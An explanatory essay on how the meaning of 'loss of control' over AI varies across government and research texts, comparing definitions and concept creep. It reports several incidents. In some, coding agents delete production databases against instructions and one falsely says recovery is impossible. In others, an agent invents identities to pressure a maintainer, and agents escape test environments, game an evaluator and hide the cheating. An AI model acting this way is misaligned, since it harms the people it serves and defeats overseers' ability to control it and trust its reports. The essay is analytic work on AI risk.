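# How the meaning of "loss of control" shifts in government documents on AI

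## What loss of control means and how a term can drift

Loss of control is a category of risk from artificial intelligence (AI). In its most general sense, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Governments began using the phrase much later. The European Union (EU) lists loss of control among four risks that makers of the most advanced AI models should assess. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the safety incidents that developers should report, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the prospect of AI systems that evade human oversight, and a House of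 Lords Library briefing categorizes his remarks under loss of control.

Official texts differ in what they mean by "loss of control". Some use it for autonomous systems that nobody can bring back under command. Others use wording that also fits a program that ignored an instruction and did some damage before its user noticed. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research warn that vague definitions could produce false alarms over minor events, which could then make people sceptical of the whole danger. It is still unclear whether the meaning has broadened over time, and whether a broader meaning draws attention away from the systems that first prompted the concern. Testing either possibility requires defining some terms first.

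### Control, oversight and misalignment

The *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. This definition combines human oversight with control over the outcome, but people can have the first without the second. Human oversight, which some laws require, is people's ability to monitor a system and step in. An official who must approve a thousand automated decisions an hour formally has oversight but probably does not control the outcomes.

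Misalignment is another distinct idea. A misaligned system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Ordinary training can produce it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries of texts. Because the raters rewarded convincing text, the summaries became more convincing but less true, with invented quotations that the raters took for real ones. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a simple system for picking up a coin that initially lay in one particular place in a video game. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the system ignored it and went to the old place.

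Neither of those systems had escaped anyone's control. Nor had the early chatbot, also described in the *International AI Safety Report*, that sent a philosophy professor threats of blackmail. It was misaligned, because nobody intended the threats, but nothing suggests that its developer had lost the power to change or withdraw it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system perfectly aligned with its developer's aims stays controllable, but that alignment isn't necessary for control, because good enough safety measures may also keep a misaligned system under control.

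An argument about goals links the two ideas. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if its overseers can't interfere. A common example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do this if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to make the switch hard to reach. Some mathematical models support this argument when systems are sufficiently capable, though the *International AI Safety Report* warns against inferring too much from them.

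The literature repeatedly distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In *passive* loss of control, people stop supervising. They hand important decisions to systems that work too fast or too opaquely for anyone to check, or they come to trust the systems so much that they no longer look. Researchers know the second habit from older machines and call it automation bias. Competition makes passive loss of control worse, since a company or government that delegates more may get ahead of one that insists on checking. In *active* loss of control, the system undermines supervision, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. A person may have designed or instructed it to do so, but most research concerns systems that do so because they are misaligned, without anyone intending it.

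Misalignment is therefore central to the usual active scenario but not necessary in the passive one, where every system may do what its makers wanted. Passive loss is also harder to identify. A ministry that has approved a system's advice for years without reading it could, in principle, start reading it again tomorrow. Uuk and colleagues describe passive loss as the stage at which complexity has made intervention "impractical or impossible", but there is no obvious date at which that stage begins.

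### Two consensus definitions and a deleted database

Most definitions of loss of control come from a single group of researchers. Stix and colleagues single out two because they come from broader groups. The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 30 countries commissioned, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems (those that can perform many kinds of task) end up outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, describes risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording appears in an appendix to the Code's safety rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints in full.

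The two texts appeared in January and July 2025, and Bengio led the Report and chaired one of the Code's working groups. The difference between them is therefore unlikely to come from separate groups working without contact, but it is still large. The Code joins its three verbs with "or", so losing any one ability is enough. The word "reliably" broadens the definition further, because people cannot reliably direct a model that follows instructions only nine times in ten. The Report's definition also depends on a condition about recovery, which the Code's definition lacks.

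Stix and colleagues give two examples that show how much the definitions differ. An AI system that games a test for a high score arguably already meets the Code's description, since the user could not reliably direct it to do the task. The more telling example is a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision, that deleted a company's production database after being told explicitly to change nothing.

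In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the working system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then produced a message incorrectly stating that restoring an earlier version would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of test and live databases.

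This is a loss of control under the Code's wording, because the agent acted against Lemkin's instruction and the ability to "reliably direct" it had failed, even though Replit could still modify its product and promptly did. It is not a loss of control under the Report's wording, because the agent never operated outside everybody's control and control could be regained quickly.

That verdict depends little on the data having been recovered. In April 2026 another coding agent erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that supplies software to car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described a founder left with a three-month-old copy. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, and the company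 eventually got its data back. Even if the data had been lost permanently, the case would still fall outside the Report's definition, because the definition concerns regaining control of the system, not the data, and neither account describes any difficulty in stopping the agent.

Apollo's reading arguably takes one sentence of the Code out of context. The definition goes on to say that the risk may emerge from deception, self-replication and power-seeking, among other things, which suggest an AI system escaping human control. More important, the appendix lists *systemic* risks, which the Code limits to risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Code also directs readers to settle doubts about the appendix by considering the severity and probability of harm. Apollo's example of one firm's deleted database fits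 the sentence but probably isn't a systemic risk. A large failure that people could quickly undo might still qualify, because the Code treats difficulty of reversal as a contributing feature of systemic risk, not an essential one. Quoting the definition without its appendix makes it broader than it is in the Code.

### Three questions to ask of any official use

The comparison suggests three questions to ask about any text that uses the term: what has escaped control, how severe is the harm, and can people regain control?

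The question of what has escaped control is often the hardest to answer. It may be a single model or a larger arrangement of people and machines. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws on a branch of safety engineering that treats a plant or an organisation as a set of controllers that keep a process within safe limits. When the process leaves those limits, control has failed somewhere, even if each part, including the AI, worked exactly as intended. What has escaped may also be the course of events itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and observes that writers often assume the one leads to the other without showing how. It adds that people could lose control of events through disruption alone, without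 any AI system gaining control of anything.

*How severe* the harm is depends, for Stix and colleagues, on how many people it affects and how badly. Neither consensus definition sets a minimum harm of its own. The text around the Report's definition adds only that severity varies and that some experts take human extinction seriously as an outcome, while the Code's definition takes its minimum from the notion of systemic risk. A text can therefore set a strict condition on recovery without specifying severity, which is a good reason to keep the questions separate.

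Apollo's scheme measures *whether people can regain control* by how hard it is to stop the system from taking further unintended actions and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. Interruption includes halting the process partway, like stopping a row of falling dominoes, but not repairing the damage already done. Apollo combines the difficulty of regaining control with severity to sort scenarios into three degrees, from minor deviations to extinction.

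The questions apply to what a document does as well as to how it defines its terms. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which is broad enough to include software that is merely erratic. They then restrict their study to AI systems that seek power and resist correction, because they consider these the hardest to recover from. Their definition therefore fits the broad meaning of the term, while the eight properties they examine, such as self-preservation and strategic deception, fit the narrow one.

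### Concept creep

Concept creep is a psychological theory of how the meanings of words for harm expand. Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, proposed it in 2016, and *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021) restates it. A concept creeps *horizontally* when it expands to new kinds of cases, and *vertically* when it expands to milder ones. Bullying is a clear example. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It later spread horizontally to adults in workplaces, to shunning and to online conduct, and vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone of equal or greater power.

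Haslam attributes this broadening to a growing cultural sensitivity to harm. He also suggested that as severe harms become rarer, people may apply the old words to lesser ones. He thought the results were mixed. A broader concept of abuse lets people recognise neglect as a problem and act on it, but it may also trivialise the worst cases.

The evidence for the theory is decent for horizontal creep and patchy for vertical creep. A study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018 found that words such as "bullying", "trauma" and "addiction" became more frequent, and that some of the concepts broadened. "Addiction" shifted from substances towards behaviour such as gaming. For vertical creep, *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports mixed findings across anxiety, depression, grief, stress and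 trauma. A meta-analysis of studies that had applied successive editions of the American psychiatric diagnostic manual to the same people found no general inflation of diagnoses between 1980 and 2013, although critics had long complained of runaway loosening. Some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had clearly expanded.

None of this research is about AI, and committees draft "loss of control" deliberately as a policy term, whereas "bullying" developed in everyday speech. Still, the two directions of creep apply well enough. Horizontal creep would mean that a phrase for AI systems beyond human command now also covers biased decisions or cyber incidents, which the question of what has escaped control would reveal. Vertical creep would mean that a phrase for irrecoverable outcomes now also covers less severe ones, such as a deleted database. That change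 would show up in the answers on severity and recovery.

The psychological work also suggests caution about what counts as evidence of creep. A word can become more common without becoming broader, so a rise in mentions does not prove creep. Creep is also a change over time. The Report and the Code define the term differently, but two different bodies wrote those definitions half a year apart, so the difference shows only that the term varies. A claim of drift needs an earlier meaning, a later one, and some reason to think that the later one grew out of the earlier.

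### Older meanings in privacy, aviation and nuclear safety

That last condition rules out more uses than one might expect, because "loss of control" was an official phrase long before governments applied it to AI. Linguists call it homonymy when one form has separate meanings, as "bank" does for money and for rivers. The senses of "loss of control" are more closely related than that, since all of them involve somebody who no longer has command of something. But the older senses did not come from the AI sense, so their appearance in a document is no sign that the AI sense has spread.

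The best documented of these uses of "loss of control" is in data protection. In May 2007 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued a memorandum titled *Safeguarding Against and Responding to the Breach of Personally Identifiable Information*. In a footnote, OMB defines "breach" to include "the loss of control, compromise, unauthorized disclosure" and similar events in which unauthorised people may get access to personal information. The memorandum came almost eighteen years before the *International AI Safety Report*. OMB updated its policy in January 2017. The new definition, as quoted by the law firm Hunton, again begins with "loss of control" and also covers authorised users who look at data for an unauthorised purpose.

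Even within privacy law, "loss of control" has more than one meaning. The American memoranda treat an agency's loss of control over the records it held as part of what a breach is. The EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation uses the phrase slightly differently, for a harm to the people whom the records describe. Its text in activeMind.legal's *Recital 85* lists "loss of control over their personal data" among the damages they may suffer as a result of a breach, along with identity theft and financial loss.

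Stix and colleagues collected uses of "loss of control" from aviation and nuclear regulators' documents. In aviation, the term can refer to an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path or to a remote pilot's inability to command a drone. In the nuclear field, it can refer to a runaway chain reaction, such as the one at Chernobyl, or to radioactive material that its licensed holder has lost. These four cases differ greatly in severity and in the prospects for recovery; missing material, for example, may be found again. In the same survey, military usage includes an adversary's seizure of an autonomous weapon. That would not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires a system to be outside anyone's control, because the adversary controls the weapon.

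Readers can usually tell an old sense from a stretched one by the noun that follows the phrase. If an AI strategy warns that citizens may lose control of their data, it is using privacy language that is older than the AI debate. If the same strategy lists data breaches under the heading of AI loss of control, and earlier versions of that category left them out, the category has expanded to a new kind of case, which would be evidence of horizontal creep. Some events fit both senses. If an AI agent sends customers' records to a stranger against its instructions, it has caused a loss of control over data, and its user has also failed to direct it.

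A search for the phrase "loss of control" will therefore return many passages that have nothing to do with AI systems escaping human control, and miss many relevant ones. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for concrete scenarios, and most of those works never used the phrase.

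## The case for a narrow meaning

Some researchers want to keep "loss of control" for autonomous AI systems that escape correction, where recovery is very costly or impossible. They argue that such a catastrophe needs its own name because it calls for preparations that everyday failures don't. If the name also covers everyday failures, they expect so many false alarms that people will stop taking the catastrophe seriously. Companies with a duty to guard against loss of control could also meet it by working on milder problems. The worry is that concept creep, a change in meaning, may lead to *dilution*, a harm in which the term no longer picks out the cases it was coined for. Different writers have defended different parts of this argument, and some parts have better evidence than others.

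### A separate name for a separate problem

The bluntest defence of separate names came in a 2024 dispute over another phrase, "AI safety". Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported that the phrase had come to cover concerns from human extinction to biased algorithms. The new American AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, objected that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly were different projects that needed different names. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, asked people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes. Some people feared that the broader meaning would draw work on bioweapons into partisan fights over content moderation.

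Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the broad sense had come first and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Yudkowsky guessed that people working on AI bias, most of whom he thought were scornful of extinction risk, were widening the vocabulary to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

A history of the term by David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, makes that guess look incomplete. Krueger says people worried about extinction took up "AI safety" around 2015 and widened it themselves to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, because the wider phrase made their own concern look more legitimate. Some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" to restore the narrower meaning. This is one insider's reading of his colleagues' motives, but if he is right,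 widening a term can benefit the people who fear the catastrophe, at least for a while. Krueger thinks the harm has been limited, although he says the Trump administration and technology interests have used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about AI that many people share.

The dispute applies only partly to loss of control. Yudkowsky was objecting to the use of one name for different kinds of problem, while the argument over loss of control is more often about milder cases of what may be the same problem. Someone could agree that unfair loans belong in a different category and still want to group a disobedient coding agent with a system that escapes permanently, because the same flaw might produce both.

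Gruetzemacher (2026) makes the most deliberate choice of a narrow meaning for "loss of control" itself. His emergency plan, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, addresses what governments should do once an AI system is already operating outside human control. He takes his definition from the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He chose it because it excludes lesser events, which he considers worrying but less urgent and in need of different treatment.

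The boundary matters because of the countermeasures that a loss of control could trigger. At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, authorities shut down power and other critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. The definition should not be so broad that a deleted database could trigger such measures. Its two halves also require different preparation. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system and then eliminate the threat. If it would be impossible, such plans cannot help, and the only useful work is done beforehand, such as installing physical switches that let people rapidly shut down energy infrastructure. Gruetzemacher also suggests that extreme events may often be easier to detect and verify than milder ones, though his plan does not cover detection.

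Yet his definition is narrow only about recovery. It is fairly broad about what has escaped control, because it includes "accidental" loss of control, which covers the passive kind as well as cases in which many systems compete for energy so fast that they exhaust the supply before people can step in.

RAND, an American research organisation, supports clarity more than narrowness. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to work with developers on "a clear, shared definition" and a set of criteria for detection. They found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. A former risk modeller at the UK institute describes a similar difficulty in *Engineering a Safer World*, calling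 the concept "quite slippery". But a shared definition could be broad. RAND's own covers failures of oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI that lead to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", and because of the word "potentially" it includes events that end well. Gruetzemacher counts it among the definitions broader than his.

The catastrophe does need a distinct name, and hardly anyone disputes this, but a qualified name such as "strict loss of control" would meet that need as well as the bare phrase would. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot that gets around a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown both technically count as loss of control, although they call for different methods of detection and different responses. An advocate of the narrow meaning could make the same point, but the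 paper still treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

### False alarms and scepticism

Stix and colleagues warn about "crying wolf". They put everyday failures in a category called "deviation", which they exclude from loss of control. One example is an OpenAI agent that bought something without permission when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

Apollo's main evidence for the exclusion is its literature review, which yielded 12 scenarios concrete enough for Apollo to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, all far above a threshold of about $1.4 billion that Apollo adapted from a US government assessment of what counts as a national-level event. Apollo infers that "loss of control" does not refer to anything that has happened so far. This inference is shaky because the reviewers picked works on the implications of future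 AI, most of which never used the phrase. The review is decent evidence of what researchers fear but little evidence of what they mean by "loss of control".

Broad use of the term produces large numbers of minor cases. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases in July 2026, citing the Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Observatory relies on what users post on X. Its researchers had earlier found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 shared transcripts, according to a June 2026 paper by Bollinger and colleagues. Yet Bollinger and colleagues use "loss of control" more narrowly, and they write that their own methods for detecting it remain untested against real incidents "because none have been confirmed".

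Still, most of these alarms are about real events. If a user posts a genuine transcript of a chatbot deceiving them, the deception happened. The alarm is false only if readers take the headline to mean that AI systems are escaping human command.

It is harder to establish whether such alarms breed scepticism, and Apollo says only that they could. The incidents of summer 2026 are the closest thing to a test. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, found an autonomous agent inside its systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days by OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then found that its Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations during evaluations. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had invented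 online identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply the phrase "loss of control" to these events but argue that they are primarily a security matter and that rogue agents are not inherently catastrophic.

Some commentators responded with disbelief. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, accused the companies of raising false alarms and relayed claims from industry insiders that OpenAI and Anthropic had exaggerated the incidents to win rules that would hold back competitors. Archer (2026) used the title *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* to reject the alarm, but acknowledged in the subtitle that the systems "still pose risks".

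This is weak evidence for Apollo's prediction, although it fits. Hussain objects to the companies' motives, which people would have questioned under any definition. The break-ins were also real. Many people reacted in the opposite way. Campaigners asked for a federal investigation, a congressional subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the response to relatively small harms "fierce". To show that the broad term causes scepticism, somebody would have to describe the same incident to different people under different names and then measure what they believed.

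### Duties met by easier work

The claim about duties is easier to check, because companies publish what they do about loss of control. In its safety framework of June 2026, xAI (2026), which develops the Grok models, adopts the wording of the EU's Code of Practice and calls exact scenarios of loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Much of what xAI proposes concerns more ordinary behaviour. It trains its models to avoid deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and tests them for both. It also tests agents in closed environments and tracks hacking ability, which an escaping system might need.

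According to the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an earlier version of the framework treated a model's loss-of-control risk as acceptable if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI announced a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The critique quotes xAI's explanation that the model still posed a low risk of loss of control because it was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse.

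Here a company did use a mild measurement as a proxy for a catastrophic risk, but it is less clear that the broad definition was to blame. The Code names deception as one of the sources of loss of control, so a test of honesty is relevant, and the problem was the pass mark. A narrower definition might even have made matters worse, because xAI regards the escape of a superintelligent system as speculation and might have found it easier to do very little if its duty had covered only that.

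The benchmarks, or standard tests, that companies commonly use also mostly measure reliability. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code lists. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned hallucination (presenting invented information as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so a developer could run all six benchmarks without testing whether its model might escape.

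But these benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, common sense and social bias, and a written question is a poor test of whether a system can copy itself to another server. The study shows that the milder properties are the ones with many ready-made tests, and those tests would tempt companies under a narrow definition too. Neither example involves a regulator accepting the easier work as sufficient.

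### Whether a narrow definition comes too late

Under a narrow definition, control is lost only when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, so nobody can correctly report a loss of control until little can be done about it. The incidents of summer 2026 would not qualify, because Hugging Face contained the intruder and the maintainer refused the malicious code. Yet the UK institute considered its case the first in which risks from autonomy and deception had appeared clearly in a real-world setting without specific prompting. Officials watching only for a catastrophe might have classified it as a computer security incident and given it no further attention.

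Stix and colleagues concede part of this, acknowledging that some of the deviations they exclude may be "canaries in the coal mine". A narrow definition is also hard to apply in practice, because responders on the second day of a four-day intrusion can't know whether recovery will be easy. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do, which would leave responders with even less information.

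Advocates of the narrow meaning can reply that people also use a definition of a risk to decide what to prevent. Gruetzemacher identifies scenarios in which recovery would be impossible so that engineers can rule them out in advance. Early signs can have their own names, such as Apollo's "deviation", just as aviation authorities investigate near misses without calling them crashes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale instead. Level 0 is normal operation, Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 5, the top of the scale, means that the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised. The institute put the summer's events at Level 2.

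This answers the objection in principle, but only if people use the second vocabulary. The institute's scale is called a "Loss of Control Risk Schema", so even a Level 2 event is labelled with the phrase, and headline writers can easily drop the number. The problem is harder in law, because a duty to report loss of control, narrowly defined, would not cover near misses unless the law named them separately. Somani and colleagues ask for detection criteria alongside the shared definition, and also want governments to consider mandatory reporting of *potential* incidents. Without provisions like these, a company could comply with a narrow reporting duty and never report an agent that had broken into someone else's servers.

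## The case that control is lost by degrees

Other researchers argue that people have more or less control, over some things and not others, rather than full control until the day they lose it. They therefore consider "loss of control" an accurate phrase for small losses as well as total ones. Bollinger and colleagues apply this view to both severity and speed, and they see loss of control as a property of the whole arrangement in which a model works. They describe this view as a recent expansion of an older idea, under which a sufficiently capable system either stayed under human control or didn't.

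One of their examples is a December 2025 accident at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted the production environment and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage. They also describe a slower, passive kind of loss, in which the operators of useful agents gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Applying an all-or-nothing definition would mean picking a day on which control disappeared. Even Stix and colleagues, who want a threshold, concede that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose starting point is hard to find.

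### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and three co-authors, gives the most general version of this view. They complain that writers on loss of control rarely define control. They define it themselves as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

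The definition doesn't mention control *over* anything. The authors argue that power over the things around us matters less than whether we can do what we set out to do. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

Chin and colleagues think that being in control has four requirements, and that AI systems can already undermine all of them:

- People must be able to set goals and change them. A chatbot that feeds someone's delusions can lead them to set unreasonable ones.
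- They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, intervening, and then repeating the process. Biased facial recognition distorts what the police sense.
- They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which the authors call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence may not have it.
- The parts of an organisation must pursue compatible goals. An Air Canada chatbot broke this condition when it gave discounts against company policy.

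Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and have long been able to. How much they lose depends on whose control we mean and at what level. An airline that can't stop its chatbot from offering a discount has lost control of that discount, but it probably still controls its pricing and certainly still controls its aircraft.

The conclusion follows from the definition, perhaps too easily. If control is the ability to reliably get what one aims for, a strike or a bad harvest also reduces it, and AI has no special place in the account. The paper's examples of misalignment even include the AI industry's ecological impact. The paper openly acknowledges that it has changed the subject from control of machines to people's control of their own affairs. A government document that uses "loss of control" without saying which of these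 it means is hard to interpret.

### Accidents as failures of control loops

Safety engineers arrived at a broad meaning in a different way. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the safety-engineering methodology that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, explains accidents by inadequate control loops instead of broken parts. In such a loop, a controller sends commands through some mechanism to the process it is supposed to manage and receives feedback from sensors. The controller relies on a *process model*, its picture of the process's current state.

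Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank patients for beds, and a nurse oversees it. Her screen updates once an hour, so she sees problems late. She thinks the system uses today's test results, but it uses yesterday's. Her override takes effect only at the next ranking. A patient waits too long even though each component works as its designers intended.

The associated analysis has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify commands that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. Barrett and colleagues apply this method to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They also consider how a control loop can degrade gradually before control fails.

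STAMP therefore allows for degrees of control but, unlike Chin's definition, also has a threshold for losing it. That threshold is a set of safe limits, or *safety constraints*, that somebody has to choose. A biased lending model breaks a bank's constraints if they forbid unfair lending, but the same model making the same decisions is under control if the bank never wrote that constraint.

The method suits failures that engineers can already diagram. Barrett and colleagues do not address alignment, systems with several AI agents, or systems that modify themselves, and they call it an open question whether the method would work for artificial general intelligence. The method therefore helps least with the systems that most worry defenders of the narrow meaning. The method also has its own history in safety engineering, so an official who borrows "loss of control" from that field hasn't necessarily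 stretched the AI term.

### Apollo's scale and its missing corner

Stix and colleagues tried to find out how large a loss researchers have in mind. They searched the 130 works in their literature review for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome and that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Forty scenarios met both criteria, and 12 of those were also concrete enough for Apollo to estimate what the outcome would cost.

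Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The other eight are two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. For half of them, Apollo found a published cost estimate for the same or a similar disaster, and for the rest it did its own rough calculations.

The result is a scale with three degrees:

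| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | 4 |

In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.

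Apollo set out to plot each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence, where persistence means how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It couldn't get separate figures for persistence, so it used the same economic estimate for both. Each scenario's two values are therefore identical, and all the points fall on one line. Apollo admits the substitution and defends it on the grounds that disasters which take longer to stop generally cost more, which is a fair assumption for blackouts and recessions.

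But this means the graph can't show an event that is mild and very hard to stop, or one that is terrible and over in minutes. The choice of definition matters most in these cases. An agent might keep copying itself to new servers and defeat every attempt to remove it, while doing almost no damage. Judged by cost, this is a deviation, which Apollo doesn't count as loss of control. Anyone worried about AI systems escaping would put it near the top of the scale. The middle degree, bounded loss of control, is also unclear. Uuk and colleagues summarise it as high in severity and low in persistence, although Apollo describes it as difficult to contain.

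### Losing control of a society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seeking power or any sudden jump in what AI can do. Apollo left this kind of scenario out because it was too uncertain.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy but, more importantly, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. If AI does that work better or more cheaply, both sources of influence weaken. Companies that insist on human oversight lose out to companies that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say.

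Losses in one area then spread to others. People might try to protect their jobs through the law, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of that profit to change laws and public opinion. Where a market already rewards something harmful, AI systems may pursue it more effectively than people did. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two stages in people's loss of economic power. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so the change could look like prosperity. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run activities outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

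The argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. This is hard to test because, as the authors say, nobody has seen a society whose institutions don't need people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If the argument is right, making each AI system do what its developer wants would not be enough, because every system could obey its owner while people in general lost their influence.

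Bollinger and colleagues cite gradual disempowerment as one way the idea of loss of control has expanded. In this scenario, humans slowly lose control of a civilisation rather than a machine. But the outcome is as severe as any in the literature, and Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible". Gruetzemacher, who prefers a narrow definition, still lists gradual disempowerment as an example. Gradual disempowerment therefore supports broadening the term to cover slow losses of control over a civilisation, but not incidents such as a deleted database.

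### The breach of Hugging Face

Mild and reversible cases need other evidence, and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face provides some. OpenAI had been training and evaluating agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the agents bypassed network restrictions between May and July and communicated across test runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the individual steps.

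In *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) also cite an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated their activity and that the attack probably grew out of attempts to game their scoring system. According to OpenAI, the first unauthorised channels date from May, but the company noticed nothing until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

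This was plainly a cyber incident, but whether it was also a loss of control depends on the definition. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the phrase for cases where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts autonomously. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them, but it had failed to constrain them for about two months and couldn't stop activity it hadn't noticed. The loss of control was partial and temporary, and a yes-or-no definition is poorly suited to such cases.

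The panel describes the incident in both ways. It says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern is that training can give agents their own goals, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI responded by promising both stricter alignment requirements and more isolated test environments.

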